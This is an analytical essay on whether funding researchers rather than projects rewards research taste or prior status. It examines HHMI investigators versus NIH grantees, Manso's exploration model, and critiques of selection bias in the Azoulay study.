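# Funding people rather than projects: does it reward research taste or prior status?

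## What does it mean to fund a researcher rather than a project?

Most research grants are project grants, in which a scientist proposes a piece of work and states its aims, and the funder decides whether the work deserves support. Under person-based funding, the funder mainly judges the researcher, commits money for some years, and lets the researcher change topic without asking. The best-known example is the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit American organisation for biomedical research. In *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced*, Tenn quotes HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, describing the policy as investing in "people, not projects".

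A funder that funds a researcher rather than a project is betting on research taste, the ability to choose problems and approaches that turn out well, even when the researcher cannot fully explain the choice. Funders cannot observe taste directly, so they rely on something closer to status, the researcher's standing among others, which may or may not reflect the quality of the work.

### Capecchi's third project

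In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, applied for a grant for three projects from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of biomedical research. According to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), the reviewers liked the first two, which built on his earlier work, but unanimously disliked the third. That project was to develop gene targeting in mammalian cells, which meant putting a piece of altered DNA into a cell so that it would find and replace the matching stretch of the cell's own DNA. The reviewers thought the chance of the new DNA ever finding its match was vanishingly small. The NIH funded the application but strongly advised Capecchi to drop the third project.

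He put almost all his effort into it. By 1984 he had good evidence that the method worked in cultured cells, and the reviewers of his next application began their critique, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel prize with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies for the work behind "knockout" mice, in which researchers disable a chosen gene to learn what it does. By then he was an HHMI investigator (HHMI, 2007).

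The reviewers had reason to doubt the plan. Capecchi, in *Gene Targeting*, later put the ratio of correctly targeted insertions to random ones at about 1 to 1,000. But he had a close knowledge of the cells that the reviewers mostly lacked. From 1977 he had been injecting DNA into cell nuclei through very fine glass needles, and he had noticed that the injected copies always joined head to tail in a chain. He traced this to machinery in the cell that matches and splices similar sequences, and he set about learning how that machinery behaved. A panel judging the plan had to estimate how likely one experiment was to work, whereas a funder judging the person would have had to decide whether he had understood the cells well enough so far to be left to follow his next idea.

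People often use this story to argue for person-based funding, but it is an awkward example because the money came from a project grant. Capecchi got his freedom by spending it on something other than what the reviewers had approved, which was a real risk. In a passage quoted in the Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience*, he wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't produced strong data within four years. Evans fared worse in Britain, where the Medical Research Council flatly rejected a similar application at about the same time, according to Slate. Nobody collects the stories of applicants who ignored their reviewers and had nothing to show four years later, so the case shows that a panel can be wrong about a plan, but not how often.

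### The R01 grant

The R01 is the NIH's most common grant for independent research. NIH's *Research Project (R01)* defines it as support for a "discrete, specified, circumscribed project" by a named investigator. The applicant sets out the specific aims on one page and the research strategy on twelve, according to *NIH R01 General Guidelines* (2025), advice from the university MTSU to its staff. A competitive application usually also needs preliminary data, early results suggesting that the experiments will work. In *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health*, a teaching case with a fictional frame, Azoulay (2015) argues that review panels came to weigh such results so heavily that grants often recognised work the laboratory had already finished.

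The panel, called a study section, consists of scientists from the field. At least three of them critique each application and score it from 1 to 9. The panel normally discusses the better-scoring half of the applications, and every member then scores those. For many years each NIH institute funded applications in order of rank until its money ran out. Institutes must now weigh the reviews alongside their priorities and budgets instead of relying on a cut-off score (NIH, *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, 2026). Faced with record numbers of applications, the NIH has also cut the share that most panels discuss to 30–35%, though the middle third remains eligible for funding (NIH, *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, 2026). The overall success rate fell from about 20% in earlier years to about 13% in fiscal 2025, according to *NIH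 grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by an NIH reviewer.

An R01 award normally runs for one to five years. The researcher then has to compete again, and reviewers consider what the last award produced. Older NIH advice, in *Questions and Answers Table of Contents*, recommended a renewal for work that logically continued the stated aims and a new application for a new direction. So an R01 holder can change direction, but eventually has to persuade a panel that the new direction is a good one.

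Reviewers of project grants have always considered the researcher too. Until January 2025, NIH reviewers gave the investigator a separate score. They now record only whether the team has the expertise and resources for the proposed work. According to NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, the agency made this change partly to keep general scientific reputation from having undue influence. The NIH thus treats reputation as a likely source of bias, yet a funder that chooses people rather than projects can hardly avoid using it.

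### The HHMI investigatorship

HHMI employs its investigators, who keep their posts and laboratories at host universities. According to Azoulay and colleagues, researchers could not apply in the 1990s. Universities nominated candidates for a limited number of slots, and a jury narrowed the list, mostly on visible achievements. It took NIH grants as a sign that a candidate could manage a laboratory, and it looked for at least one high-impact paper written without the candidate's former supervisor. It then examined the remaining candidates' records and future plans in depth. The first term depended on academic rank: three years for an assistant professor, five for an associate professor and seven for a full professor. Among the investigators in the study, who were appointed from 1993 to 1995, 70% got five years.

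For renewal, investigators submitted their five most notable papers from the past five years and a short proposal for the next five. They published 29 articles on average in the first five years, so the limit made volume count for little. They then defended their work in person before a panel of eminent scientists from outside HHMI. Investigators regarded the first review as fairly lax and based more on whether they had taken on uncertain new projects than on results. The economists found that the second review depended much more on performance. Anyone who failed received two more years of funding, enough time to look for other support without closing the laboratory.

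In 2018 HHMI extended the usual first term from five years to seven, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. Scientists now enter through an open competition, and HHMI requires at least seven years in an independent faculty post, with no upper limit on career stage. It can renew the appointment indefinitely, seven years at a time. Its scientific leadership decides on renewal based on a panel's assessment, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. In one recent round HHMI chose 26 people from nearly 1,000 eligible applicants and promised each about $11 million over the seven years, as GEN reported in *HHMI names 26 new investigators while investing 300m in their work*. By comparison, Azoulay put the average R01 in 2015 at $1.7 million over three to five years.

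The blogger José Luis Ricón, in a review on Nintil, described the two-year phase-out as still in place in about 2020. He put the renewal rate above 80% and the median length of support at 16 years. He also corrected a common exaggeration, the claim by Azoulay and colleagues that the typical R01 cycle lasts only three years. Fewer than 10% of R01s are that short, and Ricón traced the claim to their pooling of grants from 1960 to 2002.

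### Real schemes mix the two

Ricón suggests thinking in terms of two extremes that hardly exist. At one extreme, a scientist proposes a well-defined and roughly achievable project, with a deliverable and perhaps milestones, and the funder stops paying if the project misses its goals. At the other, the scientist gets every assistant and instrument without paperwork, answers to no one, and keeps the money for life regardless of the results. He thinks the people who came closest to the second extreme were wealthy people who paid for their own research, such as Alfred Loomis, who used his Wall Street profits to equip a superb private laboratory.

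Everyone else is somewhere in between. An NIH panel swayed by an applicant's name is partly funding the person, and HHMI is partly judging the project if it turns down a gifted scientist because the planned research looks unpromising. Ricón guesses that the NIH is 80% projects and 20% people, and HHMI 70% people and 30% projects. Individual scientists also mix the two. HHMI investigators apply for R01s, and R01 holders spend part of their money on other things they want to try, as Capecchi did on a large scale.

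Nearly all funders, whether they back people or projects, give support for a fixed term and then review it. They do this because nobody will start work that takes years to look successful if support can be withdrawn at any moment, but a funder that can never withdraw support may end up paying indefinitely for nothing. Much of the difference between the R01 and the HHMI appointment is in how long the term is and how lenient the review is.

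Funders also differ in how they get to know a researcher. Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation from 1932 to 1955, wrote notes for new officers, which Ricón excerpts. Weaver advised officers to visit fellowship candidates in their laboratories and talk informally, and he thought it proper to visit scientists at home. He distrusted written references because he thought referees expected other candidates' backers to hide faults and exaggerate strengths, and so did the same in fairness to their own candidate. He preferred to build close relationships with many shrewd scientists over many years and talk with them continually about young researchers, so that the foundation's files held enough opinions to check one against another. He also told officers to fund only candidates of unquestioned excellence and to treat any hesitation as a no, as they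 would if asked "Is this egg fresh?"

This method is probably better than reading references, but it has two weaknesses. A young scientist whom none of the trusted advisers has met does not appear in the files, however good his or her taste. And officers who know candidates this well will judge more than their science. Weaver mentions a man who was almost surely the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, but who did not bathe and swore so violently that most people would not work with him. He had no students and no job. Weaver had a practical reason to care about this, since a scientist nobody will work with gets little done, but the same reasoning could let an officer mark down anyone who is merely unlike the officer's friends.

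### The case for trust and the case against

One argument for funding a researcher rather than a project is that a written plan contains only part of what its author knows. Someone who has spent years on a problem may have good reasons for preferring one approach but be unable to explain them well enough to convince a panel of strangers. If the funder insists on a full justification, the researcher will propose something easier to justify. Plans also go out of date. Azoulay and colleagues stress that HHMI investigators can quickly move money and effort away from a failing approach, while NIH grantees have to map out experiments far ahead and have limited room to change them between reviews.

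But nobody can check a choice that comes without reasons. Insight and stubbornness may look much the same from outside for years, because good risky bets often fail too. A funder that cannot examine the reasons will fall back on visible signs such as prizes, well-known supervisors and the opinions of people it already trusts. It may then use reputation as a proxy for quality without having decided to. Panels can also judge plans to some extent. Azoulay cites an analysis in which Li and Agha found that NIH panels' scores correlated strongly with the later success of the research, and one famous mistake in 1980 does not outweigh that finding.

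HHMI's own statement of its philosophy, which Impala reproduces in *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, is that exceptionally talented scientists will make fundamental discoveries if they have resources, time and freedom. At least three claims are packed into this view, and they need different evidence:

1. Taste exists and lasts. Some researchers choose problems better than others of equal skill and means, and those who have chosen well before tend to do so again.
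2. Funders can detect it. With the information available at the time, they can pick such people out from others who have merely been lucky or well connected.
3. Freedom makes it productive. The same researcher does better work when free to change direction than when tied to a plan.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others. If taste is real but funders cannot see it, a lottery among competent applicants, with generous terms for the winners, might do as well as an expensive search. If funders can see it but freedom adds nothing, they could pick the same people and give them ordinary project grants. The third claim could hold without the first because the theory behind it, which Azoulay and colleagues take from earlier work by Manso, concerns incentives and doesn't require researchers to have unusual taste. In this theory, people explore untested approaches when early failure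 does them little harm and long-term success is well rewarded. A funder encourages this best by committing in advance not to cut them off after a bad start, even if it would later prefer to.

Most of the evidence compares people who received person-based funding with people who did not. A gap between the two groups can include a selection effect, which arises because the funder picked people who would have done better anyway, and a treatment effect, which the funding itself caused. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, and enthusiasts tend to cite this result for all three claims at once. If the gap were purely a selection effect, it would suggest that HHMI can spot something, which might be taste but might also be technical skill or a well-run laboratory, and it would not support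 the third claim. If the gap were purely a treatment effect, we would learn nothing about anyone's eye for talent. The third claim would also remain unsettled, because HHMI gives its investigators more money and better feedback along with their freedom.

Funders of AI alignment research face the same choice. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, including when the systems become too capable for people to check all their work. Plans are hard to judge because researchers disagree about which problems matter, and a proposal built around current AI models can be out of date before the grant ends. This pushes funders towards judging people. But the field is young and many applicants are new to it, so they often have no long record to judge, and the experts best placed to vouch for them may well be their friends or colleagues.

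## What did the comparison of HHMI investigators with NIH grantees find?

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. They preferred an estimate that an HHMI appointment nearly doubled the number of papers a scientist published in the most-cited 1%. A simpler calculation on the same data gives an increase of 43%. Either increase would be remarkable for a change in funding terms, if the funding caused it.

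Gustavo Manso, one of the economists, had worked out a theory of how to get people to try untested ideas. They compared HHMI and the NIH because the two funders differ on the points that matter most in that theory.

### Manso's model

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models an employer and a worker, who could equally be a funder and a researcher. The researcher works for two periods, each ending in success or failure, and can use a conventional approach with a known chance of success or try a new one whose chance nobody knows. The new approach looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional one. Manso calls it exploitation when the researcher uses the conventional approach in both periods. Exploration means trying the new approach first, then keeping it if it works and otherwise returning to the conventional one.

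Suppose a researcher chooses between two approaches in each of two periods. The conventional approach works half the time. The new approach always works if the idea behind it is right and never works if it is wrong, and the researcher gives the idea a 35% chance of being right. The new approach is less likely to succeed in the first period, but trying it shows whether the idea is right. If it is, the researcher is certain to succeed again in the second period. If it is wrong, he or she returns to the conventional approach and succeeds half the time. The expected number of successes is 0.35 + (0.35 × 1) + (0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025, compared with 1.0 for using the conventional approach twice. Trying the new approach first therefore produces slightly more successes on average, even though the first attempt will probably fail.

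More generally, let p be the conventional approach's chance of success, q the new approach's chance at first, and r its chance after one success. Over two periods, exploring produces more successes than exploiting when

q > p / (1 + r − p).

In the example, the threshold is one third, so 35% is just high enough. The threshold falls with more periods because the researcher has longer to use what they learned from the first attempt. Over five periods, the explorer in the example can expect 3.05 successes and the exploiter 2.5.

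Now suppose the researcher cares only about successes that the funder rewards. The table shows how many to expect under different funding rules.

| Funding rule | Conventional approach | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Every success counts, and funding continues after a failure | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Every success counts, but a failure in the first period ends the funding | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Only success in the second period counts, and funding continues after a failure | 0.50 | 0.675 |

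A sensible researcher will choose the conventional approach if an early failure ends the funding, even though exploring new approaches would produce more in the long run. Exploring becomes the better choice when the funder tolerates early failure and rewards only later success.

### Why forgiveness is not enough

A researcher who does nothing will also fail early, and the funder often can't tell idleness from a bold idea that didn't work. Manso therefore adds a third option, shirking, and assumes the funder sees results but not what the researcher did. He then works out the cheapest set of payments that makes the researcher choose to explore.

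For his graphs, Manso uses a 25% chance of success for a shirker, 50% for the conventional approach, and 30% for the new approach, rising to 70% after a success. If both approaches require the same effort, his formulas give the total payments below, in multiples of the researcher's cost of working for one period.

| Results in the two periods | Cheapest contract for the conventional approach | Cheapest contract for exploring |
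|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Failure, then success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Success, then failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0.7 |

The contract for exploring pays a little to a researcher who fails twice and nothing to one who succeeds and then fails, because the funder uses results to infer what the researcher did. With these odds, a researcher using the conventional approach has a 25% chance of a success followed by a failure, compared with 9% for an explorer. The explorer is more likely to fail twice, at 35% compared with 25%. The large payment for two successes is mainly meant to stop the researcher from idling.

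The funder's commitment matters as much as the payments, because with these numbers no series of one-period contracts would make anyone explore. If the funder rewards success in the first period, the researcher chooses the conventional approach, and if it rewards failure, the researcher does nothing. The funder has to promise in advance to judge the whole course of the work. Manso also shows that explorers need prompt feedback, because they have to know whether the first attempt worked before choosing the next step. The threat of dismissal can help or hurt exploration, because it discourages both idling and trying anything likely to fail.

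The model covers how to encourage exploration, but not how much of it a funder should want. With the odds in Manso's graphs, exploring produces 0.86 expected successes over two periods, compared with 1.0 for the conventional approach. The work would have to last about five periods for exploring to be the better choice. Similarly, Azoulay told MIT News in 2009 that the right mix of exploration and exploitation was still an open question.

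The model also leaves out research taste. Every researcher has the same abilities and faces the same odds, so the model bears only on the claim that freedom makes people more productive. Manso leaves to later work how contracts might attract creative people and put off conventional ones. In practice a funder can hardly separate a contract's effect on how people work from its effect on whom it attracts. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a study of what researchers want from grants, concludes that changing a grant's terms to alter researchers' strategies would also change which researchers hold the grants.

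A laboratory experiment can separate them, because experimenters can assign incentives at random. Manso helped run one in which participants managed a simulated lemonade stand, choosing its location, price and recipe. They started with a workable strategy in the business district but could discover a better one at the school. Some earned a share of the profits only from the second half of the game, so early losses cost them nothing. These participants explored more, and found the better strategy more often, than those who earned a fixed wage or a share of the profits throughout. Huang (2025), in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, registered a repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, which was still under way in March 2026. The original experiment is cleaner evidence for the mechanism than any comparison of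 real funders, although managing a simulated lemonade stand is very different from doing research in a biology laboratory.

### The scientists in the comparison

HHMI's lenient first review, stricter second review and two-year phase-out resemble the contract for exploring. The match isn't exact, because HHMI rewards long-run success mainly with another term of support and doesn't pay anyone for failing. An R01 has no phase-out, so its funding stops if the NIH declines to renew it.

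Azoulay and colleagues tracked the 73 HHMI investigators through 2006 and compared them with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and then worked on NIH grants. Ordinary R01 holders would have made a poor comparison because HHMI chooses scientists who are already unusually successful. The prize committees chose people in much the same way as HHMI does, but earlier in their careers, and often included the same or similar judges.

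Even so, the HHMI investigators were well ahead before HHMI appointed them. In his review on Nintil, Ricón compared the two groups at the time of appointment and at the end of their careers, without statistical adjustment.

| Average for HHMI investigators divided by average for prize winners | Before appointment | End of career |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 1.76 | 2.05 |
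| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 2.28 | 2.65 |
| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

Ricón's career figures imply about 21 papers in the top 1% for the average HHMI investigator and 8 for the average prize winner. Much of that difference existed before the HHMI appointment. The ratio between the two groups' top-1% counts rose by only 16%, but this understates the change after appointment because the final totals include the earlier papers.

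The economists tried to correct for the head start by estimating each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment. They interviewed senior HHMI administrators about what the jury looked for and chose proxies for it, including the total R01 money the scientist had won and the number of high-impact papers on which the scientist was last author, usually the head of the laboratory. The estimate also took account of gender, degree, type of laboratory and career age.

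They then trimmed the sample to 417 people, 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prize winners, to make the groups easier to compare. They also gave more weight to the prize winners whose measured characteristics were most like those of HHMI investigators. The reweighted group is meant to stand in for scientists whom HHMI could well have chosen but did not. This works only if the measures capture what the jury saw in the candidates. They may not, which is the main reason to doubt that the estimates are causal.

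### How large was the difference?

Azoulay and colleagues estimated the effect in several ways. The simplest treats the whole gap in output between the two groups as the effect of HHMI funding, which certainly overstates the effect because the HHMI investigators had a head start. Reweighting the prize winners reduces the gap, but this still compares different people, who may differ in ways that nobody measured.

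A difference-in-differences estimate instead compares how much each group's output changes, so a permanent gap between the groups doesn't affect it. For example, if HHMI investigators went from two top papers each to four after appointment, their output would have doubled. If prize winners went from one to 1.5 over the same years, theirs would have grown by a factor of 1.5. The estimated effect would be 2 divided by 1.5, or an increase of a third. The estimate is wrong if HHMI investigators were already improving faster than prize winners and would have continued to do so without the appointment.

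The authors' preferred estimate, the semiparametric difference-in-differences, combines the two corrections by comparing changes in output and giving most weight to the prize winners whose records made an HHMI appointment look likely. If those prize winners in the imaginary example had gone from one top paper to only 1.2, the estimated effect would rise from a third to two thirds, so the choice of method can change the estimate substantially.

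By the preferred estimate, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment. They published 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations and 97% more in the top 1%. The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 96%, the number usually quoted. The increase is larger for more highly cited papers, so the appointment went with better papers on average as well as more of them. Dividing 1.97 by 1.39 suggests that a typical paper's chance of reaching the top 1% rose by about 40%.

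The plain difference-in-differences estimate for the top 1% is much lower, at 43%. According to Ricón, the authors concede that their preferred method is more vulnerable than the plain one to trends that began before the appointment. The 43% figure therefore seems safer, and it is still a large effect, but it has had much less attention. Ricón quotes an essay, *We Need a New Science of Progress*, that describes the result as a 96% greater likelihood of producing breakthrough work. This is looser than the study's claim, which is about the number of highly cited papers.

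The size of HHMI's advantage also depends on the comparison group. According to MIT News, the 2009 working paper also compared HHMI investigators with 92 holders of MERIT awards, which the NIH gives for highly promising projects. In raw counts, HHMI investigators had twice as many top-5% papers as the prize winners and three times as many top-1% papers. They had about as many top-5% papers as the MERIT holders and 50% more top-1% papers. Ricón lists MERIT among the NIH awards that resemble HHMI's. The smaller gap could mean that MERIT holders were closer to HHMI investigators in ability, or that their funding terms were closer to HHMI's.

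HHMI investigators took four to five years after appointment to pull ahead of the NIH grantees, roughly as one would expect if they had started uncertain projects and needed time to make them work. A funder that judged the scheme by its results after three years would probably have concluded that it made no difference.

Part of the later gap comes from a decline in the prize winners' output of top papers over the period. Ricón noticed the decline, which the paper doesn't explain.

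### Did they take more risks?

HHMI investigators could have had more highly cited papers simply because they were better scientists, or because the HHMI name attracted citations. Manso's theory makes the more unusual prediction that people who are free to explore should both succeed and fail more often. Azoulay and colleagues looked for both effects by comparing each scientist's papers with his or her earlier ones. They counted a paper as a hit if it was cited more than the scientist's best-cited paper from before the appointment, and as a flop if it was cited less than the least-cited one. They adjusted for the longer time older papers have had to collect citations.

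HHMI investigators had more hits and more flops than the prize winners. They published 35% more papers that fell below their own earlier worst. The paper gives this result considerable weight because, if HHMI had merely picked excellent scientists, there would be no obvious reason for them to publish more bad papers.

But the 35% increase in flops doesn't show that a typical HHMI paper was riskier. The same scientists published 39% more papers overall, so flops would have risen by about as much if each paper's chance of flopping had stayed the same. This comparison is rough because the two figures are separate estimates. The case for bolder research has to rest more on the hits, which rose faster than output, and on what the papers were about.

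The economists measured changes of subject using the keywords attached to each paper. After appointment, HHMI investigators' keywords overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier work, relative to the prize winners. A wider range of journals also cited their work. Both results fit with scientists moving into new areas, though the shift in keywords is modest.

The evidence that HHMI investigators moved into newer areas is weaker. Azoulay and colleagues also measured how recently a paper's keywords had come into use, assuming that scientists at the frontier use newer ones. Ricón points out that the effect was about 0.027 years, or ten days, and wasn't statistically significant under plain difference-in-differences. HHMI investigators seem to have changed direction more than the prize winners, but not towards noticeably newer topics.

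HHMI investigators kept applying for NIH grants, and the review panels scored their applications more harshly. This may be another sign that the investigators were proposing riskier work, which panels tend to dislike. But scientists who already had HHMI money may also have put less effort into their applications.

HHMI investigators also trained more scientists who later won early-career prizes. In the working paper's figures, they trained an average of 1.13 each, compared with 0.24 for the prize winners they were compared with. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that adventurous students and postdoctoral researchers sought out HHMI laboratories. If so, the freedom HHMI gave investigators attracted talent even where it didn't change how they worked.

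### Was HHMI really lenient at first?

The theory applies only if HHMI tolerates early failure in practice as well as in policy. Investigators believed it did, and Azoulay and colleagues checked this against HHMI's decisions. HHMI ended the appointments of 15.5% of investigators at the first review and 28.3% at the second. A scientist's achievements since appointment predicted the outcome of the second review but not of the first.

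This is close to what Manso recommends, with early results counting for little and later ones for a lot. But renewal was not guaranteed. If the 28.3% is a share of those who had passed the first review, only about 61% of investigators passed both. Ricón's figure of more than 80% for renewals fits the first review but is too high for the second in this group.

Ricón showed that few R01s last only three years, so the first term of most HHMI investigators in the study was not much longer than a typical R01. The two kinds of funding differed more in what happened when a term ended.

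### What the authors did not claim

HHMI investigators had more money than the prize winners, and the study shows no gain in papers per dollar. Some of the HHMI money replaced other funding, since the investigators went from having more NIH support than the prize winners to having less. But a funder with a fixed budget would have to give up several ordinary grants for each HHMI-style appointment. An increase in papers per scientist isn't enough to show whether that would be worth it, because the answer depends partly on how much more valuable a paper in the top 1% is than several less remarkable ones.

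Azoulay also doubts that the scheme would work on a much larger scale. HHMI supports about 250 investigators, chosen from a narrow elite, and relies on eminent scientists to interview them and judge their work. A funder the size of the NIH would soon have to move beyond that elite, and it isn't clear that other researchers would respond to the same freedom in the same way. The funder would also need far more reviewers willing to read the work closely instead of counting papers.

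The researchers did not recommend that the NIH adopt HHMI's model. They told MIT News that much of the public benefit of science comes from later refinements of a discovery, for which shorter and more tightly defined grants may be perfectly suitable. Azoulay thought science might benefit from different kinds of funders. He called the study "the first word on the topic, not the last," and hoped to bring randomised trials to science policy.

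## Did HHMI make its investigators better, or only pick them well?

Nobody disputes that some of the gap between HHMI investigators and prize winners is a selection effect. Azoulay and colleagues' reweighting can remove that part only if they measured everything that both impressed HHMI's jury and predicted later success.

The jury had much more information about candidates than the economists, who used counts of papers, citations and grant money. It read candidates' work and plans, and HHMI interviews people in the later stages. A juror who reads a candidate's three most-cited papers may see that one original idea runs through all of them, or that a collaborator supplied the idea each time. The citation counts would be the same in both cases. The universities that nominated candidates probably knew even more, because they had watched them work for years.

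Experts do seem to notice things that such data don't capture. In *Scientific Grant Funding*, a review of research on grants, Azoulay and Li (2022) describe evidence that NIH panels' scores predict research output better than quantitative measures alone. The panels' advantage is greatest among the top-scoring applications, and nearly all of HHMI's candidates are of that standard. This is encouraging for funders who rely on judgement, but it makes any estimate that leaves out that judgement harder to trust.

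### A good jury and a useless grant

To see how large this effect could be, suppose one scientist in ten is strong and averages four hits a decade, while the rest are ordinary and average one. Each scientist's count varies around that average by luck, following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events.

A strong scientist has a 19.5% chance of getting exactly three hits in a decade, and an ordinary one has a 6.1% chance. But ordinary scientists are nine times as common, so among 1,000 scientists, about 20 strong ones and 55 ordinary ones will have exactly three hits. Only about 26% of those with three hits are therefore strong.

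An economist who looks for controls with three past hits will get this mixture, and in the next decade the controls will average (0.26 × 4) + (0.74 × 1) = 1.8 hits. Suppose a jury also chooses among people with three hits, but reads their papers and talks to them, and 70% of its picks are strong. Its picks will average (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 1) = 3.1 hits. That is about 74% more hits than the controls, even though the grant did nothing.

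Comparing each scientist with his or her own past does not remove the problem. Both groups had three hits in the first decade, so a difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the same amount from each and still gives 74%. The method can remove a lasting difference in ability if that difference shows up in the earlier records. Here it did not, because most of the controls had just had an unusually lucky decade.

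The table shows how effective the useless grant would seem with juries of different skill. The last column gives the jury's chance of picking a strong candidate, divided by its chance of picking an ordinary one with the same record.

| Strong scientists among the jury's picks | Average hits in the next decade | Apparent effect of the grant | Jury's preference for strong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
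| 26% | 1.8 | 0% | 1 |
| 52% | 2.6 | 43% | 3 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 74% | 7 |
| 84% | 3.5 | 97% | 15 |

The 43% and 97% rows match the study's plain and preferred estimates for papers in the top 1%. In this invented world, a jury could produce the smaller figure by being three times as likely to pick a strong candidate as an ordinary one, which seems achievable for good scientists who have read the work. The larger figure would take a remarkably good jury. The example can't show how much of the real gap came from selection, because real ability has more than two levels and the economists matched on more than one number, but it does show that moderate private knowledge could produce a large apparent effect.

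The bias grows if the jury has removed many of the best people from the pool of controls. Suppose 100 scientists have three hits, 26 of them strong, and the jury takes 20, of whom 14 are strong. That leaves only 12 strong scientists among the other 80. Controls drawn from those 80 will average about 1.5 hits, so the useless grant will seem to have more than doubled output.

Matching can also make a difference-in-differences estimate worse. If the economist used all scientists as controls, their average would be 1.3 hits in both decades. The jury's picks would go from 3 to 3.1, so the estimated effect would be 3%, close to the true value of zero. That closeness is partly a coincidence, because a less skilful jury's picks would have had fewer hits in the second decade, making the grant look harmful. But controls chosen for their high past counts tend to have fewer hits later, which inflates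 the estimated effect. This may be one reason the study's preferred estimate, which reweights the prize winners in this way, is more than twice the plain one. The plain estimate may have some of the same bias, because the prize winners had won their prizes for early success.

### Ricón's critique

In December 2020, Ricón began Nintil's series *Fund People, not projects* with the HHMI study. Other papers had cited the study more than 400 times by then, all favourably as far as he could see. He was worried that such a large claimed effect had received so little scrutiny.

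He pointed out that the economists' model of who got an appointment explains only about 16% of the variation. In a follow-up post on Nintil, he noted that only two characteristics in the model, the number of top-1% papers and being female, were statistically significant. Being female seemed to predict selection about four times as strongly, which he did not think could be right.

The 16% does not by itself discredit the comparison. If luck had decided the other 84%, the comparison would be almost as good as a lottery, whereas a model that predicted every appointment perfectly would leave no similar scientists to serve as controls. The comparison's reliability depends on how much of the 84% was luck and how much was the jury's judgement of ability. Ricón bets that it was not random. He is probably right, given how carefully the jury looked at candidates, but nobody has measured the proportions.

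He also thought the groups differed too much for statistical adjustment to correct. Every HHMI investigator had at least one paper in the top 5% before appointment, while some prize winners had none. By the end of their careers, the most successful of the 393 prize winners had 38 papers in the top 1%, less than twice the HHMI average. The most successful of the 73 HHMI investigators had 144. If the groups had been alike, the much larger one would probably have contained some of the most extreme records.

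The career totals are weak evidence of an initial difference, because they include whatever HHMI's support added. The records from before the appointments are better evidence, and they show that the leading investigator already had 2.7 times as many top-1% papers as the leading prize winner. Reweighting corrects for part of this difference, but a jury that selected so strongly on things the economists could measure probably selected on other things too.

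In his most interesting argument, he compares the unexplained decline in the prize winners' output of top papers to what happens after someone picks the 100 investment funds with the best returns over the past five years. Some of the funds have skilled managers and others have been lucky, but their records look the same. Afterwards, the lucky funds' returns drop while the skilled managers keep doing well. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The same thing happens to the controls in the invented example.

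Prize winners may have declined because they had to spend more time seeking NIH money, not only because of regression to the mean. If so, HHMI's protection from that would be a real benefit. The timing also counts against selection alone. Lucky controls should start to fall back soon after their good run ends, allowing a year or two for papers already on the way to publication. But HHMI investigators took four to five years to pull ahead, which fits better with new projects slowly producing results. A jury could have produced the same delay by picking people whose best work was several years off, though that would take unusual foresight.

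### How good are the authors' replies?

Azoulay and colleagues anticipated much of this. Their main reply is that excellence alone would not explain the extra flops, but flops rose only about as much as total output. They also concede that they cannot rule out that the jury was skilled at finding scientists "destined to push the scientific frontier outward". Such scientists might have had more hits and more flops under any funder.

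Perhaps, then, the jury recognised exploratory scientists before their papers showed it. The authors reply that, before appointment, the two groups were very similar in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals citing them. This makes it less likely that HHMI simply chose people who were already exploring more, but it can't rule out that the jury spotted tendencies that had not yet appeared in their papers. The measures may not be very sensitive either. In Ricón's unadjusted figures, about the same range of journals still cited the two groups' work at the end of their careers, after many years of supposedly different behaviour.

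The authors also doubt that HHMI's jury was better at judging hidden promise than the prize committees, since the same people, or the same kind of people, often sat on both. This argument is stronger, because if the prize committees could spot hidden promise, many of the prize winners would have it. But the prize committees chose people earlier in their careers, and the same judges would probably choose better with several more years of work to read.

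Their last reply is that candidates who liked to explore could hardly have sought out HHMI directly, because scientists could not apply in the 1990s. Ricón answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate such people anyway. Nomination may even have strengthened selection, because a university with few slots had to choose among colleagues it knew well. Scientists now enter through an open competition, so the reply does not apply to HHMI's current scheme.

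None of these replies solves the selection problem, though the one about the juries reduces it. The gap appeared slowly and research topics changed, so HHMI's support probably had some effect. But hidden selection would mostly raise the estimates, so even 43% looks more like a high guess than a cautious one.

### What HHMI gave besides freedom

Even if the appointment did make HHMI investigators better, the 2011 study cannot show which parts of it mattered, because almost all of them arrived together. HHMI gave its investigators money, long-term support, freedom to change subject, feedback from eminent scientists and a famous name, and the appointment may have brought them better students. HHMI also required them to spend 75% of their time on research, a rule that R01s do not have.

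HHMI varied the length of the first term by academic rank, so comparing long and short terms would also mean comparing full professors with assistant professors. Money and time are hard to separate elsewhere too. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham examined about 222,000 grants to large American research universities and found that a grant one year longer was worth about $500,000 more on average. Grants longer than six years were extremely rare.

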